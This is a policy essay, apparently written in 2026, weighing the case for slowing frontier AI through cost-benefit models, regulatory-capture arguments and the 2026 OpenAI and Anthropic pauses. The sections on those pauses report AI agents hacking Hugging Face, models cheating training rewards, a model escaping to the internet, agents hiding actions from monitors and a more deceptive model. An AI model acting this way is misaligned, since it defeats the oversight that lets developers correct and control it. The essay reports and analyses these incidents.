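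| Score for a safe Chinese win | Slowing cuts the American risk to 15% | Slowing cuts the American risk to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 74% | 84% |
| 50 | 65% | 80% |
| 100 (as good as an American win) | 36% | 60% |

If slowing halves the risk of disaster from 30% to 15%, even someone who thinks a safe Chinese win would be as bad as a disaster should accept a drop in America's chance of winning from 90% to 75%. If slowing cuts the risk only to 25%, that person should reject the same drop, and so should someone who gives a safe Chinese win 50 points.

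## The objection that slowing delays benefits and protects large companies

Even if every country slowed down together, people would wait longer for any benefits AI brings. Some supporters of a slowdown have personal reasons to worry about this delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

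### How many lives a delay could cost

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, a slowdown that postponed it by a year would lead to 31 million more deaths. That is 0.38% of the 8.2 billion people who would die in a disaster that killed everyone. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than 0.38 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

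The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| AI would prevent every death | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent one death in 20 | 0.04 |
| The year's pause has a 5% chance of lasting 30 years | 0.93 |
| People saved by AI live 10 more years, while the average person has 40 left | 0.09 |
| 100 billion future people count too | 0.03 |

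The fourth row reflects Nick Bostrom's worry that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Even a small chance of this raises the average delay from 1 year to 2.45. The fifth row counts years of life instead of lives, because medicine mostly saves old people and a disaster would kill children too. But if AI could make old people young again, they would gain as many years as anyone else, and the answer would go back to 0.38.

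People who doubt the benefits of AI often point out that they would arrive slowly. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that products have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them, and that many people won't want to be the first to try them. Even so, if cures take ten years to reach everyone, starting a year late postpones every step by a year. A delay does less harm only if something else is holding the cures up. For example, if today's models can already design more drugs than hospitals can test, waiting a year for a better model may lead to few extra deaths. Most of the proposed limits would also leave existing models in use, and the compute cap would move chips towards customers, some of whom develop drugs.

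If future people count equally, almost any useful delay is worthwhile. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, considers this a reason not to count them equally, because doing so favors safety so heavily that innovation becomes impossible. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also objects to using a special framework for AI policy instead of the ordinary tools people use for housing or medical policy.

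### Bostrom's best waiting time

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument from lost lives. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

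The choice is also rarely between now and never. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

*p* is the chance of disaster today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m* before the launch (1/40) and *n* after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. In effect, the launch should wait until the risk removed by another year of research no longer outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year.

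| Chance of disaster today | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research reduces the risk quickly, a short delay is enough, and if progress is very slow, waiting usually isn't worthwhile.

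The short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's simple model uses a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but deaths are concentrated in old age and only about 0.76% of people die each year. With the 0.76% rate, the wait in the second row and middle column rises from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less because today's population will age while it waits. The model therefore overstates the deaths from short delays about threefold.

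Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until developers have a system that is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Each month of waiting removes more risk at that stage because developers can study the system itself and use it to help with safety research. He adds that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

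Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Suppose those other threats, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and ordinary deaths don't count. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years, when the risk from launching is just under 1%.

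### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

The economist Charles Jones put money into the calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derived a rule for how long to keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. People should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth AI brings, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary spending. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, the cost is 6% and people should continue. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and they should stop immediately. Jones chose both risk figures only as illustrations, but they show how much depends on a number nobody knows.

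The value of life also rises as people get richer, so even a worthwhile gamble should end at some point. If each doubling of income added the same amount of happiness, Jones's rule would allow 40 years of AI growth at a 1% annual risk. People would become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Economists more often assume that extra money loses its value faster, so that happiness has a ceiling. Under one standard version of that assumption, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

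Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to adopt AI:

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, longer lives justify taking substantial risk, but even unlimited wealth does not. Campaigners for faster AI development would therefore have a stronger argument if they focused on medicine rather than GDP.

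Giving future people more weight lowers Jones's limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This result assumes that the only choice is to adopt AI now or never. If adoption can wait a year, future generations still get longer lives and lose very little by waiting for a safer version. Jones noted that a delay might be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added the option of a pause to the model. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden reported that a pause was best in some cases.

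### How rules could protect the leading companies

Safety rules have fixed costs. Suppose auditors, safety staff and lawyers cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that sells $50 billion worth of AI and 20% for one that sells $100 million worth. A licensing requirement adds a delay and a risk of refusal, which a start-up with a year's cash may not survive. Rules can therefore favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, according to Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They were most likely to drop small vendors, and Google's relative share grew.

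Limits on open models would also help the leading AI companies. Anyone can download an open model and run it on rented chips, which restricts how much OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Developers can't monitor or recall an open model once they release it, so a rule requiring them to do either would effectively ban open models.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) repeated David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, and Liu Dian of Fudan University told the newspaper that tests and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". The article also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market became public. Global Times has its own side to promote, since Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face this spring. The timing is still a fair reason for suspicion, though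 Amodei had another recent reason to write, the attack on Hugging Face.

American critics suspect several motives. Thompson believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that slower progress would also ease the business problems that rapid model improvement causes for frontier companies. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) notes that the companies released stronger models within weeks of endorsing a slower pace, and advises readers to ignore the companies' statements about risk.

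Companies may want to slow an expensive race, but this is regulatory capture only if the resulting rules hold back other companies more than the ones asking for them. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models does the opposite, because it restrains the leading companies while others catch up. The charge of regulatory capture fits licences and compulsory audits better.

The objection also applies to a badly designed compute cap. If research were limited to 15% of a company's compute, OpenAI could comply by using more of its chips to serve customers. A new laboratory with no product uses nearly all its compute for research, so it would have to leave most of its chips idle. A cap would need to exempt small developers to avoid protecting the large companies it is meant to slow.

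### Exemptions and lobbying

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the company with $100 million in the example would avoid nearly all of the $20 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Revenue is a more useful test for this purpose than a fixed limit on training compute, which will catch smaller and smaller companies as chips get cheaper.

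Open models are harder to exempt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But the best open models are only about six or seven months behind the best closed ones. A law that blocks any model with a certain ability will therefore apply to open models about half a year after it applies to Anthropic. If the law instead covers only the most capable models at any given time, open models stay exempt, but anyone can download a model with the dangerous ability about half a year later. Legislators can't fully protect the public from such an ability and also fully protect open publishing, so a restriction on open models isn't by itself proof of regulatory capture.

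Large AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against strict state rules on AI. Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Brockman's funding of Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the large companies want regulation to protect them from competitors.

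Companies that oppose rules can still engage in regulatory capture, because weakening rules is also a way to shape them in their own interest, as the technology industry did with SB 53. A weak national law that cancelled stronger state laws might benefit the leading companies more than any licensing requirement would.

Better evidence of regulatory capture would be companies lobbying against exemptions for small firms, or asking for licences that their own existing models would receive automatically. After a rule took effect, researchers could also check whether fewer AI companies started up where it applied than elsewhere.

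Share prices could also help show whether slowing protects large companies. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's waiting period. Investors may have expected the rule to shield Anthropic from competition, or they may have liked something else in the announcement. A fall in smaller rivals' value at the same time would have made the first explanation more likely.

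### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause can also make AI's later progress more abrupt. Bostrom warns that chips could pile up, along with the unused methods that Lifland calls a "software overhang". The table shows how much more effective the first training run after a pause could be than the last one before it, assuming the same yearly growth as the estimate of America's lead (2.8-fold for compute and threefold for methods).

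| What continues during the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 8.4 times | 71 times |
| Methods only | 3 times | 9 times |
| Chips only | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| Neither | No change | No change |

A 71-fold increase is about as large as the growth in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The same growth would have happened without a pause, so the developer would be no further ahead. But the increase would come in one step, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

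The top row is a worst case, because methods improve more slowly when nobody can train large models. A trick that works on a small model often fails on a big one, and researchers find out only by trying it. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, although customers would still pay for a lot of computing. Safety research also accumulates during a pause. If alignment advanced far enough in that time, a large jump in capability afterwards could be safer than several small ones would have been.

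The end of a compute cap could cause a jump too. A company that went back from using 15% of its compute for research to using 64% would immediately have 4.3 times as much research compute. By Tadepalli's formula, its software would then improve about 1.9 times as fast, even with the same staff and AI assistants.

One way to prevent a jump is to stop the stock from building up, which is partly why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Another is to release it gradually. If the law let developers double the effective compute of their largest run every three months, they would take about 18 months to use up a 71-fold increase. Raising a compute cap by a few percentage points each quarter would work similarly. Gradual release only works if the government can still enforce it after the pause, when companies will be especially impatient.

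In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed continuously, which he compares to flattening the curve in an epidemic. This leaves less pent-up progress than a full stop would, but it also gives less time for research that needs years.

Some people who want AI to arrive quickly may have reason to support a slower pace. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A steadier pace could bring AI sooner if it avoids accidents that would halt development.

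Self-driving taxis are a good example. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California suspended its permits, and General Motors gave up on the taxi business the following year, citing cost and competition. Waymo, which had expanded more gradually, went on to run the largest service in the country.

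Whether the same would happen with frontier AI depends on how much a slower pace reduces the risk of accidents. Suppose developers at full speed have a 20% chance each year of an accident that stops work for two years. On average they work for five years and then lose two, so they average 71% of full speed over time. If working at 80% speed cuts the chance of an accident to 5%, their average rises slightly, to 73%. If it cuts the chance only to 10%, their average falls to 67%.

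## What happened when research was slowed or paused

Biologists have twice stopped research because they feared its results, and both pauses lasted long enough to observe what followed. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused parts of their work in 2026, but mostly for days or weeks.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for resistance or toxins, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Most other gene splicing could continue.

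Nobody inspected laboratories or could punish them. Berg later wrote that all scientists observed the moratorium. His claim is hard to prove but plausible, because few laboratories could do the work and they depended on one another for materials. Cohen, for example, had asked laboratories that wanted his plasmid to promise not to make dangerous combinations with it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, and a few stayed off limits. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began to relax the rules within three years, as evidence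 grew that most gene splicing was safer than Berg's group had feared.

The scientists used those seven months well, partly because they had a narrow question to answer. The episode is good evidence that researchers can stop and agree on precautions. It isn't evidence that stopping prevented a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small.

The rules came under strain once there was money to be made. By 1977 several teams were racing to produce insulin in bacteria. One at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the experiment. A Harvard team had to travel to a British military laboratory to work with human DNA under strict enough containment. Genentech, founded in 1976, had no NIH grant to lose because it was a private company. It built the human insulin gene chemically, which the strictest rules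 did not cover, and won the race.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading between mammals, to learn how it might start a pandemic. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In 2014, federal laboratories in the United States had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. The government responded that October by halting new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch through the air. It asked scientists with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects at first and later exempted at least ten, including animal research on MERS that scientists needed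 to test treatments.

The NIH knew which projects it was funding, so it could enforce the pause fairly easily. Deciding which experiments the pause covered was harder. A funder may also still rely on scientists to report what happens in the laboratory. In 2016 the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, continue some work on condition that it report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said the group had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

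Officials spent the three-year pause commissioning a study of the risks and benefits, consulting an advisory board and writing a review policy. They lifted the pause in December 2017. The new review panel examined only a handful of projects over the next few years. The policy did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind.

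Frontier AI shares one advantage with these fields, which is that only a handful of organisations can do the work, but its funding is very different. Most of the biologists depended on a single public funder and had little to sell. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, so no agency can stop their research by withholding a grant. An AI company that waited seven months would also risk losing its customers, while the biologists risked losing credit for a discovery.

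### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The 2023 letter did not persuade any leading laboratory to pause. Anthropic had promised in its policy since 2023 that it would not train a model without adequate safety measures. The Next Web reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and committed only to matching its competitors' efforts. Executives therefore decided on most of the later pauses as situations arose.

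A company can pause training, internal use or release. If it pauses training, its models stop improving, but it can still sell the finished ones and use them in research. If it pauses internal use, its agents can't cause accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. If it pauses only release, customers wait while training and internal use continue.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Length |
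|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Use by selected organisations | About two months, until a similar model went on sale |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed in July | Some training of unreleased models; outside hacking tests | Other training | Several weeks, with some training still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of models meant for customers | Smaller training runs, products | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run |
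| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Products | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Work on a successor | Shelved |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Start of pretraining | Other research | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's future frontier models | Use in research on capabilities | Other uses | 14 days each |

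The training pauses in August and September affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments for the summer's incidents, because a model can learn to collect the reward by cheating. This gave them a reason to pause this stage in particular.

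According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. This pause in use was separate from the two-week training pause. OpenAI also slowed down because of preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

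Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development of a model at the critical level. She wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra was at that level, although the company said in its own statement only that it might be. Some Astra training and testing continued under tighter security. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Any voluntary threshold has this weakness, because the company that reaches it can also change what it must do next.

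Withholding a model from customers may not slow AI development. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were still using it "heavily" for coding, for work by agents and for generating data. Keeping such a model private still protects the public from people who would misuse it.

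The US government forced one pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class open to everyone, on 9 June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company suspended both Fable and Mythos within a week, after American officials said people could get around the safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) added that agencies within the same department had tested and approved the model days before its launch. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had passed on findings about the model, and its chief executive had discussed the issue with officials. The episode shows that Washington can halt a release very quickly. It is a poor example of a predictable rule, because a company that had passed the government's own test could not have known what else it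 had to do.

Anthropic's November measures differed because no accident prompted them. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It announced this pause three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, so customers already had a very recent model.

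### How anyone else could tell

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has withheld a release, because they can see that the model isn't on sale. They could confirm that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to take the companies' word for the reasons. The evidence for the pauses in training and internal use, and for the 14-day wait, comes almost entirely from company statements. Anthropic also decides which of its models advance the frontier enough to need the wait. The embedded evaluators now working with Anthropic could check its records.

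The timing of the announcements makes the problem worse. OpenAI described its August pause in the past tense. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated the company's first halt to July and reported that the second came hours after a disclosure on Friday, 25 September. OpenAI later said the second pause began on 20 September. If that is right, the public learned of it five days late. Training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn of this until Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 23 October.

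Anthropic's statements in August were more confusing. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging in public. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents. So it had probably stopped some training before it said that no pause was necessary. Both statements can be true, because the first was about whole models and the second about particular training environments.

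This matters if the companies are in an assurance game, because a pause can't reassure rivals who don't know about it. An analyst told Axios in mid-August that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it were the only company that did not pause. Anyone at OpenAI who believed this had a reason to hurry, even though Anthropic had probably slowed down too.

### What the companies did with the time

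Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so the head start was potentially valuable. But repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws, and a delay does little good if they lack the staff to make repairs.

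During and after the August pause, OpenAI put stronger barriers around any program that runs code written by a model, cut riskier work off from the internet and extended its monitoring. Anthropic made similar changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that around 150 product engineers had moved to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Such criteria are a better way to end a pause than a fixed date, because they keep a team on the security work until it is done. But Nolan dates the first reassignments to April, so Anthropic could do some of this work without stopping training.

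One part of Anthropic's pause may have reduced safety for a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that it gave no date for restarting them. Stopping was sensible while the test environments leaked, but it also meant that independent testers could learn less about the models.

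OpenAI's August measures did not solve the problem. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, which the new controls were meant to prevent. OpenAI paused again, reacting much faster than it had before the Hugging Face attack.

The second pause produced the clearest safety gain. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released a fix, so outsiders can confirm this part of the gain. OpenAI also barred live internet access during frontier training.

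Other repairs are less certain. METR and Redwood Research, two evaluators, had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified this. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, so the standard for restarting was still largely OpenAI's own confidence.

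The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that a check can work, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a test result, the week after it had paused training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how harmful the model would have been.

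It is too early to judge the November delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Six weeks could be enough to tighten security around a data centre. It is much harder to say what six weeks of alignment research should achieve, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether the research has achieved enough.

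### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals slowed too

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company with billions in quarterly revenue.

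The permanent safeguards may delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. If that work accounts for half of a company's research compute, monitoring raises the total compute needed by 10%. Under Tadepalli's formula, software progress would then be about 4% slower with the same labour. Over a year, that is a delay of about 15 days, slightly longer than the August pause.

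There is little sign that either company fell behind. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped on those days, it would have lost only a tenth of an eight-month lead over China. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of announcing the first pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for the model was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may have briefly lost the top position by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-6 Astra on 9 November, but by 17 November Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

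Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Stopping all work at Anthropic for six weeks would erase about half of a three-month lead, but only the pretraining of one model is on hold. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by days, not weeks. Investors did not seem worried either, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though the same essay contained a lot of other news.

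Pausing can help a company compete for staff. When OpenAI announced the August pause, several of its senior safety and ethics staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

The two companies slowed some of the same kind of training at around the same time because both had just had accidents. When Nolan wrote in early September, they were the only leading laboratories known to have paused advanced training. Altman had discussed a joint pause with OpenAI's staff by 11 September, but Siddiqui thought rivals might be hard to persuade. Both companies kept releasing models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from the days after Anthropic's disclosure, noted that Claude Fable 5.1 was already out and that Astra would follow soon.

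Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. The record so far supports him. A leading company can stop for two weeks, fix some serious flaws and lose almost nothing, so it is hard to argue that every unilateral pause is ruinous. But the pressure to restart would be greatest if a company stopped all frontier development for several months while its rivals carried on, and none of these companies has done that yet.
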